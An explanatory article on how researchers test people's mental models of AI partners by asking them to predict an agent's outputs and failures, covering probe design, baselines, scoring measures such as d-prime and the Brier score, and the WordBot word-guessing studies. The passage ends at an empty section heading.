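# Testing what people know about an AI partner by asking them to predict its moves and its mistakes

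## What is a mental model of an AI partner, and why test it by prediction?

A mental model of an AI partner is a person's beliefs about how an AI system behaves or works, which they use to anticipate what it will do. One of the main ways researchers who study cooperation between people and machines test the accuracy of these beliefs is to ask people to predict the system's actions and compare the predictions with what it does.

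Suppose a person plays ten rounds of a geography quiz with an AI system as a teammate and sees the correct answer after each round. Researchers then ask the player what the system will answer to the next question, which of twenty further questions it will get wrong, and why. The player might reply that it will answer "Canberra", that it will miss most of the questions about rivers, and that it probably learned from texts that mention capitals more often than rivers. Researchers can check the first two predictions as soon as the system answers, but the explanation is harder to check because it is about the system's inner workings.

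The quiz system is an agent, meaning an AI system that chooses actions or gives answers, alone or with a person. A probe is any question or task that makes the player reveal part of their mental model. The researchers need a reference account, their own checked description of how the agent behaves, to mark the replies. A table of the agent's answers to several hundred questions might be enough for the quiz, but a reference account takes far more work for an agent that plays a strategy game or writes software.

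### Where the idea comes from

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of a mental model back to Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described thinking as the use of "small-scale models" of reality. In 1971 Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, wrote that nobody has a city or a government in their head, only selected concepts and relationships that represent it. *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* (Doyle and Ford, 1997) quotes him calling such a model fuzzy and incomplete. In the early 1980s the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory of human cognition, notably in his 1983 book *Mental Models*.

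Engineers had meanwhile arrived at the same term separately. They studied people who steer vehicles or supervise automatic machinery, and to calculate how well an operator would perform, they had to assume something about what the operator believed. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, a report published as a journal article the following year, noted that this community had used the concept for at least twenty years before cognitive psychologists took it up. They also worried that it had come to mean everything a person knows, in which case research on mental models would find only that people must know something to do their jobs. They therefore defined mental models by purpose, as the mechanisms people use to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. They conceded that this definition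 did not wholly separate mental models from knowledge in general, but it did specify which knowledge to look for.

The concept of a mental model spread from supervised machines to office software, to programs that recommend music, and then to agents that share a task with a person, as in the word-guessing game that Gero and colleagues studied in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) reports that use of the concept in research on human-AI interaction has grown steadily since 2018.

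### The user's model and the expert's model

Testing a mental model requires distinguishing it from the correct description of the system. The standard version of this distinction comes from psychologist Donald Norman's 1983 book chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*. Norman called the device the target system, *t*. Teachers, designers and scientists devise a conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which should be accurate, consistent and complete. The user has a mental model, *M(t)*, which need not be any of these as long as it works. Researchers never see *M(t)* directly, so they work with their own model of it, *C(M(t))*.

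A test compares *C(M(t))*, the beliefs that the researchers managed to draw out, with *C(t)*, the description they take to be true. A poor score may therefore mean that the person misunderstands the agent, that the probe drew out the person's beliefs badly, or that the researchers have the agent wrong. Norman accordingly wanted a good conceptual model of the system in place before anyone tried to understand how people interact with it. For an AI agent, a reference account serves as that model. Unlike with a pocket calculator, no designer can write down the rules by which a large neural network picks its answers, so researchers have to build much of the account from the agent's observed behavior.

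In his main example, Norman watched people think aloud while solving arithmetic problems on three kinds of hand-held calculator. All of them had reasonable experience with the machines, yet they pressed the CLEAR button several times before each new problem on every machine, although only one of the three kinds needed clearing. One person, halfway through a problem, balked at pressing CLEAR for fear of erasing more than the display. Several mixed up which feature belonged to which calculator. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and that people have only a limited ability to "run" them in their heads. He also concluded that the models are unstable, because people forget the details of a system, especially one they have not used for a while. Finally, the models lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices.

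These observations apply fairly well to AI partners. If mental models are unstable, a score describes a person's beliefs on the day of the test. If people confuse similar devices, what they have learned about one chatbot is likely to affect their predictions about another. Norman also noticed that people's mental models include doubts about the models themselves, and that people often feel unsure of knowledge that is complete and correct. The accuracy of a person's predictions and their confidence in them are therefore separate things to measure.

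The extra presses of CLEAR reflected a mistaken belief about the mechanism, but the habit gave people a single rule that worked on every machine and spared them from keeping count. Norman thought it a sensible simplification. A model can be wrong about how a device works and still be adequate for using it.

### What a system does and how it works

Researchers distinguish functional models, which are beliefs about what a system does and how to use it, from structural models, which are beliefs about how it works inside. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives an everyday example. A novice believes that a computer shows whatever they type and keeps it once they press "save". The novice may know nothing about memory or disks, yet correctly predicts that switching the computer off without saving will lose the work. This functional model is good enough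 for writing letters. A structural model becomes useful when the computer fails to power on, because knowing how to use a computer doesn't help the novice repair it.

Structural knowledge does not seem to come from use alone. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Tell Me More?* with AuPair, their own music recommender, which used machine learning to assemble playlists. They gave 62 people a 15-minute tutorial on its features, and gave about half of them another 15 minutes on how it worked internally, such as how it determined that two artists were similar. Everyone then used AuPair at home for several days. At the start and on the fifth day, participants answered questions about which action would get the station to play a given kind of music. The group with the longer tutorial did better both times, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. The lack of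 improvement may be partly because participants did not learn whether their answers had been right.

A more recent study of a writing assistant suggests that a structural model is not always the better one to have. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested next sentences, and planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half the participants had watched a video on how to use the assistant. The others had watched a longer one that also explained how a language model produces the suggestions and how the platform filters them. A short quiz showed that the second group understood the system better. They also found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters had more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suspect overtrust,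 where feeling that they understand a system makes people check it less.

The result needs some caution. A pilot with eight people had the opposite result, and 67 percent of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, against 42 percent of the other group, which could matter in a task about spotting bad grammar. The assistant also ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations old by 2026. Still, the result is plausible. The listed contents of the longer video cover how suggestions come about but not how often they contain mistakes, and a person can understand the first without knowing the second.

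The letter-writers did not know the assistant's error boundary, the line between the cases an agent gets right and the cases it gets wrong. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) includes this boundary in its definition of a mental model, along with the system's strengths and weaknesses. The study's 45 participants saw French speech with a machine translation into English, and decided which sentences to send to a professional translator so that a separate program could answer a question about the passage. Participants responded most to visible defects, such as English that broke off or sounded unnatural. They had the most difficulty with errors that depended on the topic, although the researchers had chosen the passages so that sports was hard for the translator and science comparatively easy. People who look only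 at the surface of the output can therefore miss an error boundary even when it is quite regular.

In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a review of 88 studies, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) report that researchers describe how people think about AI using not only functional and structural models but also models based on analogy or on likeness to a human being.

### Why researchers ask for predictions

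Asking people whether they understand an agent is the simplest way to study their mental model of it, but people who say yes are reporting a feeling, which the agent's behavior can't disprove. Kulesza and colleagues describe an earlier study in which explanations of a recommender's choices led people to believe that they understood how it worked. The researchers in that study had not measured people's mental models, so nobody could tell whether the belief was justified.

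A prediction commits the person to a claim that the agent's behavior will confirm or contradict. Checking that claim is unusually easy when the agent is software. Researchers can log everything the agent does, or wait until the player has made a forecast and then give the agent the same question. If the agent's answers vary, they can repeat the question a hundred times and record how often each answer comes up. A human teammate asked repeatedly would get tired, remember the question and perhaps change their mind. Prediction also tests a mental model in the way people use it, since in Norman's account a model's purpose is to let a person understand and anticipate a system.

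Recent agents make prediction tests more useful, but they also make it harder to keep the reference account up to date. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues point out that generative and agentic systems are opaque and adaptive, and increasingly act on a user's behalf across files, applications and the web. Their example is a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out. If the belief is wrong, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. A test could ask the programmer whether the agent will open one of these files, and running the agent on a harmless copy of the project would give a definite answer. That answer holds for that version of the agent with those settings, and an update may change it.

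### What each probe can miss

Prediction tests take several forms, and each leaves something out. In action prediction, people say what the agent will do or answer next, but they can be right without knowing anything about the agent. A quiz player who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and assumes the agent knows it too, can predict its answer correctly without having played a single round with it. Even a run of correct predictions does not show which beliefs produced them. Rouse and Morris made a similar point about engineers who assumed an imperfect mental model for an operator and adjusted it until it reproduced the operator's performance. The engineers could not conclude that they had found the operator's own model, because any number of imperfect models might have matched the performance equally well.

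In failure forecasting, people predict only whether the agent will succeed or fail on a given case. This comes closest to testing knowledge of the error boundary, but it does not show whether they know what the mistake will look like. It also overstates people's knowledge when the agent is good. If the quiz agent gets nine questions in ten right, a player who always forecasts success will be right nine times in ten without identifying a single failure. When people forecast through a choice that can lose them points, the choice reflects caution as well as belief. Han and colleagues took points away for every sentence that participants sent for re-translation, and took more away when an undetected error led to a wrong answer. Participants with only basic French tended to send more and more sentences as the task went on, apparently to avoid the larger penalty. It is hard to separate what they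 believed about the translator from their fear of losing points.

The remaining probe is to ask people to explain what the agent does. Explanations can reveal the reasons behind a prediction and may bring up something the researchers had not thought to ask about. But people cannot always put what they know into words. Rouse and Morris cite air traffic controllers who had difficulty describing their mental picture of the traffic, and operators of industrial processes whose accounts of what they would do did not match what they then did. Rouse and Morris add that experts may tell a questioner what they think the questioner wants to hear. Somebody also has to grade an explanation, which is slower and more open to dispute than checking an answer against a log.

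All these probes can change the mental model they are meant to measure. Andrews and colleagues warn that a question directs attention to things the person had not considered, so someone asked how far an AI system deserves trust may become more skeptical of it. The quiz player who has just predicted where the agent will go wrong will probably watch for mistakes in later rounds, and may well end up understanding the agent better than a player who wasn't asked.

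## How is a prediction test built and scored?

Most prediction tests follow the same steps. Researchers choose a set of cases, let people watch or work with the agent on some of them, and decide whether to tell people how each one turned out. They then ask for predictions on new cases without giving feedback. In the geography quiz, the ten rounds played together are the learning phase and the twenty further questions are the test.

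### Choosing the cases and showing the agent

The choice of cases limits what a score can mean. A score on questions drawn at random from the agent's ordinary work describes how well people would predict it in ordinary use. But an agent that is right nine times in ten will fail on only about two of twenty such questions, which is too few to judge whether a player knows the error boundary. Researchers who care about failures therefore add more of them, which makes the test less like ordinary use. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, a guide to measuring whether people understand AI systems that explain themselves, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) call for a clear rationale for the chosen cases and suggest testing people on both typical and atypical ones.

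Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one of the more careful tests of whether explanations help people predict a neural network's output. They used two networks, both tiny by current standards. One labeled sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a person's record to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. Each first studied 16 inputs with the correct label and the network's label, then predicted the network's label for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same test inputs again.

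Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. This gives the explanations a little too much credit, because participants had also seen the examples again and were taking the test a second time, and no group went through both rounds without explanations. Some participants also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, so a low score may partly reflect poor memory.

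The test inputs were never among the explained examples. This matters because some explanations contain the answer. LIME, a method that lists the words or facts that most influenced a decision, also displays the network's output, so a participant could copy it without understanding the network. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and testing, one of them with a model that answers questions about pictures.

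Feedback in the learning phase affects which beliefs people can form. Quiz players who see only the agent's answers can learn its habits, but they can spot its mistakes only on questions whose answers they already know. Players who also see the correct answers can start to learn the error boundary. Researchers withhold feedback in the test phase because players would otherwise keep learning, and their later predictions would be better informed than their earlier ones.

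### Asking for the prediction

The two standard kinds of question come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the system to produce a different one that the researchers specify. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard both as simplified tasks for when it is too difficult to study the intended users at their real work. They left open how to simplify a task without losing what matters about the real one.

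Hase and Bansal used a variant of the counterfactual question in which they edited the input themselves and asked what the network would do with the edited version. This is easier to run at scale than having people invent their own edits. One review in their test read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the network had labeled it positive. An algorithm changed it to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and participants had to predict the new label, which was still positive. Three of six replies were correct before participants saw an explanation, and five of six afterwards. Automatic editing can produce sentences, like the edited review, that no reviewer would write. Hase and Bansal defend including them on the grounds that the network will produce an output for any input, but these sentences matter less to someone who only wants to anticipate an agent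 in everyday use.

In the quiz, a forward question might be "What will the agent answer when asked for the capital of Brazil?" A counterfactual question might be whether the agent would still give that answer if the question also mentioned Rio de Janeiro, which tests whether the player knows what the answer depends on. Before seeing any explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants got 69.7 percent of forward predictions and 63.1 percent of counterfactual predictions right, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The margins of error are wide enough that the two kinds of question may have been equally hard.

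Sometimes a person does not know enough to predict the AI's answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its other answers. One explanation was that humans live about 80 years on average, so a monkey would not outlive a human. Annotators then had to predict how the model would answer when asked whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some thought the explanation was enough because it showed that the model compares lifespans, but others thought it did not help because it did not mention turtles or sharks. So the researchers told annotators to set a question aside unless the explanation logically implied an answer. The score, simulation precision, was the share of the remaining questions on which the prediction matched the model's output.

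Hase and Bansal instead required a prediction for every input, so that an explanation could not score well by covering only a few cases. Leaving out cases where people can't make a prediction makes sense for judging an explanation, but in a test of a person's mental model, being unable to predict what the agent will do is part of the result.

Agents that drive vehicles or play real-time games act continuously, so researchers also have to choose when to ask for predictions. One method comes from research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. In 1988 Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on fighter cockpits, introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers stop a simulation at random moments, blank the screens, and ask the operator, for instance, where the other aircraft are, which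 of them is a threat and where it will be shortly. They check the replies against the simulator's records. Operators cannot prepare for the random stops or look up the answers on the blank screens.

When the question about the near future concerns an AI teammate, it amounts to an action prediction. Questions about the present help researchers interpret the answer. A player who wrongly expects the agent to attack may misunderstand how the agent fights, or may not have noticed that it has hardly any units left. Pausing the task to ask questions might disturb it. In two studies that Endsley published in 1995, stopping the simulation did not noticeably change how people behaved during the trial, but these results leave open whether repeated questions change what people learn about a partner over many sessions.

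Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people to rate their confidence in each prediction and write down their reason for it. The reason can show that someone made a correct prediction for the wrong reason. To score explanations, they suggest breaking an expert's explanation into concepts, relations and propositions, and counting how many of them appear in the person's version. Their three-sentence example, on how a car's cruise control works, contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. The percentage that the person includes may indicate how complete their mental model is. It doesn't reflect any false beliefs they added, so researchers would have to count those separately.

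### Why studies use different methods

Researchers have not settled on a standard procedure. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, the review of 88 studies, found that some studies evaluate how well people understand one particular system, while others look for the everyday theories people hold about a whole class of systems. Prediction tests suit the first aim, because researchers can only check a prediction against what a particular agent does.

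According to the review, the choice of method depended more on the type of AI system and the customs of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. This was especially true of research on predictive and explainable AI and on autonomous or driver-assist vehicles. The review offers nine guidelines for choosing more deliberately. It is sensible for the method to depend partly on the system, because a freeze only works when there is an ongoing task to pause. Custom is a weaker reason for choosing a method, because a person may do well on one kind of probe and badly on another.

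Sanchez, Yun and colleagues sort the methods into four families. In one, researchers lead the conversation, as in interviews and open questions. In another, participants lead it by thinking aloud or teaching back what they have understood. In the third, participants make structured judgments, as in comprehension scales and prediction tests, and in the fourth they produce something, such as a drawing or a set of sorted cards. The methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare.

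Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting it, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding it. Hase and Bansal had participants rate, on a seven-point scale, whether each explanation showed why the system had reached its decision. For the movie reviews, they estimate that raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. They found no evidence that the explanations people rated higher helped them predict better.

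Hoffman and colleagues therefore advise using more than one method. To limit the work, they suggest giving the slower probes to a representative group of 10 to 12 participants. If the quality of those participants' mental models matches their performance, later studies might measure performance alone.

### What a score has to beat

A score means little without a baseline. In action prediction, the simplest baseline is chance, which is 25 percent when the agent picks one of four options with equal probability. If the agent prefers one option, always predicting that option gives a higher baseline. In failure forecasting, the corresponding baseline comes from always forecasting success.

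These baselines don't account for how well people can predict the agent's answers from their own knowledge of the subject. The own-answer baseline does, because it is the score a person would get by submitting their own answers as predictions. Suppose a quiz player can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and the agent can answer 85. Even if they never miss the same question, both are right on 65, so the player can predict at least 65 of the agent's answers this way without having learned anything about the agent.

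Researchers who don't account for people's own knowledge of the subject will credit them with a mental model of the agent that they may not have. If the agent answers questions about capital cities, a geography teacher will seem to understand it better than a beginner, even if the teacher only knows more capitals. An explanation that happens to teach some geography will also seem to have improved people's understanding of the agent.

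Researchers can measure the baseline by having players answer the test questions themselves and counting how often their answers match the agent's. If a player's predictions match the agent's answers more often than the player's own answers do, that is evidence that the player knows something about the agent. The order of the two tasks may matter, because a player who has just answered "Canberra" may be more inclined to predict that the agent will too. Researchers could also have a second group make the predictions without ever having seen the agent. In failure forecasting, people can use their own knowledge by assuming that the agent will fail wherever they would. Researchers can compute a baseline for this by treating each of the player's own wrong answers as a forecast that the agent will fail.

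Hase and Bansal's networks were right on about 81 percent of the movie reviews and 83 percent of the income records, so on an ordinary sample, someone who recognized the correct labels could have scored above 80 percent while knowing nothing about the networks. To prevent this, they chose test inputs so that, for each label, each network was right on half and wrong on the other half. Guessing the correct label then scored only 50 percent. They used a screening test to check that participants understood this balance, so participants had no reason to assume that the network was usually right. Because of the balancing, the participants' score of 69.7 percent does not show how often they would predict the networks correctly in normal use.

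Some agents don't always give the same answer to the same question, which puts a ceiling on how accurately anyone can predict them. If the quiz agent answers a question with "Canberra" 80 times in 100 and with "Sydney" otherwise, a player who knows this and always predicts "Canberra" will still be wrong about one time in five. A fair test compares the player's score with this ceiling as well as with the baselines.

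### Scoring forecasts of failure

Suppose a player looks at 100 new questions and flags the ones they expect the agent to get wrong. The agent gets 70 right. The player flags 20, and the agent gets 12 of those wrong.

| | Agent wrong | Agent right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player flags the question | 12 (hits) | 8 (false alarms) | 20 |
| Player does not flag it | 18 (misses) | 62 (correct passes) | 80 |
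| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct forecasts:

accuracy = (hits + correct passes) / all cases = (12 + 62) / 100 = 74%

A person who never flags anything scores 70 percent, and the player's four-point lead over that score could easily be luck. The player flags only 20 questions, 12 correctly and 8 wrongly, and a fair coin tossed 20 times comes up heads at least 12 times in about one attempt in four. Yet the player clearly knows something about the error boundary, because someone who flagged 20 questions at random would catch six failures on average, and would catch 12 or more only about twice in a thousand attempts. Accuracy hides this knowledge because most of the cases are successes, which are easy to forecast.

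Balanced accuracy gives failures and successes equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (hits / all failures + correct passes / all successes) = ½ × (12/30 + 62/70) ≈ 64%

By this measure, always forecasting success scores 50 percent, whatever the agent's success rate.

A third measure, d-prime or d′, comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. It uses the hit rate H, the share of failures that the player flagged, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of successes that the player flagged:

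d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here H is 12/30, or 0.40, and F is 8/70, or about 0.114. Their z-values are about −0.25 and −1.20, so d′ is about 0.95. A player who flags failures and successes at the same rate gets a d′ of zero.

The advantage of d′ is easier to see with a second, more nervous player, who flags 44 questions and catches 21 of the 30 failures.

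| | Never flags | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, of 30 | 0 | 12 | 21 |
| False alarms, of 70 | 0 | 8 | 23 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 74% | 68% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 64% | 69% |
| d′ | undefined | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The second player's accuracy is lower than that of a person who never flags anything. But the two players' d′ values are almost the same, so they are about equally good at telling failures from successes and differ mainly in how willing they are to flag. Balanced accuracy rises by five points from the first player to the second, so it still partly reflects willingness to flag. This matters when people lose points for wrong forecasts, as they did in Han and colleagues' translation study.

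Using d′ means assuming that people's doubts about the agent follow two bell curves of equal width, one for failures and one for successes, which researchers often cannot check. d′ also cannot be calculated when a player flags all or none of the failures, or all or none of the successes, so researchers usually adjust the rates slightly in those cases.

None of these measures shows which player is the better partner for the agent. If a missed failure is ten times as bad as an unnecessary check, the first player's errors add up to 188 units and the second player's to 113. Hoffman and colleagues similarly point out that a 90 percent success rate would be remarkable for a spinal surgeon but worrying for a specialist in carpal tunnel operations. People have to decide what score is good enough for the purpose.

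### Confidence and calibration

A flag does not show how sure the player was, so researchers can instead ask for the probability that the agent will succeed on each question. They can then check calibration, which is how closely a player's confidence matches how often they are right. If a player is well calibrated, the agent succeeds on about 40 percent of the questions to which the player gives a 40 percent chance of success.

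The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of success, o is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and N is the number of cases. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose the first player gives every flagged question a 0.40 chance of success and every other question 0.775. The flagged questions contribute 8 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.16 = 4.8, and the others contribute 62 × 0.0506 + 18 × 0.6006 = 13.95. Dividing the total, 18.75, by the 100 questions gives a score of 0.1875. Someone who says 0.70 for every question scores 0.21.

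These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since the agent succeeded on 8 of the 20 flagged questions and on 62 of the other 80. If the same player had been certain each time, giving 0 to the flagged questions and 1 to the rest, the score would have been 0.26. That is worse than the constant forecast, although the player's flags are exactly the same. The following formula explains the difference:

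Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent succeeds, and here it is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Resolution reflects how far the success rates in the player's two groups of questions differ from the overall 70 percent, and it is 0.0225 for both the modest and the certain player. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between what the player forecast for each group and what happened there. It is zero for the modest player and 0.0725 for the certain one, so the penalty for overconfidence is larger than the 0.0225 benefit of knowing where the agent tends to fail.

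The constant forecast of 0.70 is also perfectly calibrated, but it does not help anyone decide which answers to check. So researchers who study confidence also look at metacognitive sensitivity, or how well a person's confidence separates their right predictions from their wrong ones. Calibration is also hard to estimate from a short test. If the agent succeeds on 8 of 20 flagged questions, its true success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent.

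### How the test changes the person

Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people for a prediction, a confidence rating and a written reason. Answering in this format may itself teach people about the agent. They report that people understand a subject better after explaining it to themselves, whether or not an instructor prompts them. Explaining an expert's answers helps too. Much of this evidence comes from students learning to solve problems, so the size of the effect with AI agents is uncertain.

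Asking for a written reason may also lower people's confidence. Hoffman and colleagues note that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that putting their understanding into words can correct this. A confidence rating given before the written reason may therefore differ from one given after it, so researchers who compare confidence across studies need to know which came first.

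Feedback on predictions probably has a stronger effect. A player who predicts "Canberra" and then sees the agent answer "Sydney" can learn from the surprise, while a player who only watches may overlook the same answer. If researchers ask for a prediction in every round and show the result, the scores will describe people who have regularly practiced predicting the agent, which ordinary users rarely do.

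Researchers can measure the effect by randomly assigning people to two groups. One group makes predictions throughout the learning phase, and the other plays the same rounds without questions. Both then take the same final test without feedback, and the difference between their scores estimates how much people learned from the questions. The group that played without questions gives a better estimate of how well ordinary users understand an agent, but its single final test cannot show how those players' beliefs developed.

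## What do people learn about an AI partner in a word-guessing game?

In the cooperative game Passcode, one player gives one-word hints about a secret word, and the other guesses after each hint. In *Passcode*, a description of the game for a public demonstration, Gero, Ruis and colleagues give the example of "toast" as a first hint and "bread" as a first guess. To do well, the guesser needs some idea of how the partner connects words. The hint "hectic" points to "busy" if the partner gives only synonyms, but it could also point to "calm" if the partner sometimes gives opposites.

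*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020) describes two studies of people playing Passcode with an agent called WordBot. WordBot had two neural networks, one for giving hints and one for guessing. The researchers first trained the networks on records of which words people associate with each other and gave them access to a database of everyday facts. They then trained the networks further with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. WordBot played well but made mistakes.

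### How WordBot behaved

To score people's beliefs about the AI, Gero and colleagues first needed a reference account of how it behaved. They wrote one only for the network that gave hints, because the two networks behaved slightly differently.

To describe how WordBot behaves, the researchers combined what they knew about its design and training with an analysis of the hints it gave in actual games. They needed both because the design alone could be misleading. WordBot's database linked Paris to France, the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and cafés, so someone who had read the design would expect hints like these, but WordBot's hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers divided their account into three components, which they propose for AI systems in general.

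Global behavior is how the agent plays over whole games. WordBot did not remember earlier rounds, rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess, and had no strategy for ordering them.

Knowledge distribution is how well the agent handles different topics. WordBot had no knowledge of pop culture because its training data did not cover it. Its hints were bad 35 percent of the time for places, compared with 11 percent for food and cooking.

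Local behavior is how the agent arrives at a single output. WordBot gave synonyms 29 percent of the time and antonyms 11 percent, and it considered a word's different meanings. In 4 percent of games, it gave at least one hint that had little to do with the target.

All three components belong to a functional model, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another. In the geography quiz, a player might know that the agent is weak on rivers (knowledge distribution) but wrongly believe that it learns from its mistakes between rounds (global behavior). Some parts of a reference account are matters of fact, such as whether WordBot had a memory, while others depend partly on judgment, such as whether a hint was bad.

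### What players talked about

In the first study, Gero and colleagues had 11 people from IBM, with an average age of 22, play alone or in pairs while thinking aloud. Each person or pair played five games as the hint-giver and five as the guesser, with WordBot in the other role. The researchers then sorted 100 of the players' remarks into ten themes.

The most common theme, with 18 remarks, was surprise, distress or mistrust when WordBot did something unexpected. One player was confused after receiving both "chill" and "hectic" as hints. Looking for a pattern in a game came up in 16 remarks, and synonyms and antonyms in 15. Players also wondered what WordBot knew (14 remarks) and what it remembered or how much weight it gave to each hint or guess (12). These are counts of remarks, so a few talkative players may have made many of them.

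Only two remarks explicitly considered WordBot's perspective. In one, a player doubted that anyone would offer "give" as a hint for "marriage", and another player answered, "Maybe a bot would." A guesser who doesn't consider WordBot's perspective is likely to read each hint as if a person had chosen it. This often works because WordBot had learned from people's word associations, but it fails where WordBot differs from people.

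When WordBot gave strange hints, some players were slow to blame it and found justifications for hints that had clearly not helped. Others blamed it at once and were slow to accept that they might have misunderstood how it related words. Players often changed their beliefs when they learned the target word, because they could then see how the hints were connected to it.

### Comparing winners and losers

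The researchers used the themes from the first study to help write a survey for the second. In that study, 89 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played only as guessers, with up to five guesses per word. They played either 5 or 10 rounds and then rated statements about how WordBot worked. The researchers called players who had won at least as often as the median player "winners" and the rest "losers".

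In the table, a higher rating means stronger agreement. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if winners and losers held the same beliefs.

| Statement about WordBot | What WordBot did | Winners' mean | Losers' mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its hints to guesses | Rarely | 3.9 | 4.6 | .02 |
| Remembers earlier games | Never | 3.6 | 4.4 | .01 |
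| Knows about pop culture | Had no training data on it | 3.7 | 4.3 | .16 |
| Knows about places | 35% of hints bad | 4.2 | 4.8 | .09 |
| Knows about food | 11% of hints bad | 4.4 | 4.8 | .26 |
| Gives many synonyms | 29% of the time | 5.0 | 5.1 | .62 |
| Gives many antonyms | 11% of the time | 3.5 | 4.6 | .01 |

Losers tended to believe, wrongly, that WordBot remembered earlier games and adjusted its hints to their guesses. Gero and colleagues describe the winners as unsure, or as suspecting that it did neither. They conclude that people who won more often had more accurate mental models, and that losers overestimated WordBot's abilities. The winners' models were not very good either, since they were not certain that WordBot had no memory of earlier games.

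The number of rounds made no significant difference to any of the survey answers. People may still have learned from playing, because nobody took the survey before the first round, and the difference between 5 and 10 rounds may be too small to matter. But ordinary play offers little evidence on some of these questions. To see that WordBot ignores wrong guesses, a player would ideally watch it give hints for the same word twice, after different guesses, and each word came up only once in the game.

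### Did the winners understand WordBot better?

The split between winners and losers is rough. Suppose the median was three wins in five rounds. A player who would win 60 percent of rounds in the long run would win two or fewer about one time in three, and be grouped with the losers. This noise makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect, so it is not a reason to think the researchers found a difference where none existed.

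The number of survey items is a bigger concern. With seven items and the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about 30 percent of the time. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.007, and none of the published p-values is that low. Still, if the answers to the items were unrelated, chance would produce three significant results out of seven only about four times in a thousand.

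The ratings on the seven items were probably related, because the losers gave the higher average rating on all of them, including the item on food, a topic WordBot handled fairly well. Winners may have been more skeptical of WordBot in general. Someone who doubted all its abilities would have seemed well informed about its memory without knowing anything specific about it, just as someone who always predicts success seems accurate when the agent is good.

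Comparing a group's ratings of different items can get around this problem. Winners rated "many synonyms" 1.5 points above "many antonyms", while losers rated it only 0.5 points higher. WordBot did give synonyms more often, so winners seem to have known something about its hints that general skepticism can't explain. For topics, however, winners rated WordBot's knowledge of food only 0.2 points above its knowledge of places, and losers rated the two equally, although hints about places were bad three times as often. Neither group seems to have noticed this part of the error boundary. Gero and colleagues suggest that the players may not have seen enough of WordBot to notice it.

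Even if winners did understand WordBot better, that might not be why they won. A player who knows that WordBot ignores wrong guesses can read every hint as a clue to the target word alone, which should help. But winning could also improve a player's understanding of WordBot, because someone who has found the word can see how the hints led to it.

Winners and losers also saw different hints, since a player who guesses the word at once sees one hint and a player who never gets it sees five. If antonyms made words harder to guess, losers may have rated antonyms as more common because they had seen more of them, in which case their ratings accurately described their own games. Win rates did not differ by age, education, native language, or familiarity with word games, coding or machine learning, which rules out some other explanations but not differences in attention or effort.

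An experiment could determine the direction of the effect. Before the first round, researchers could tell a random half of the players that WordBot has no memory and sometimes gives antonyms, and then compare how often the two groups win.

### Turning the survey into predictions

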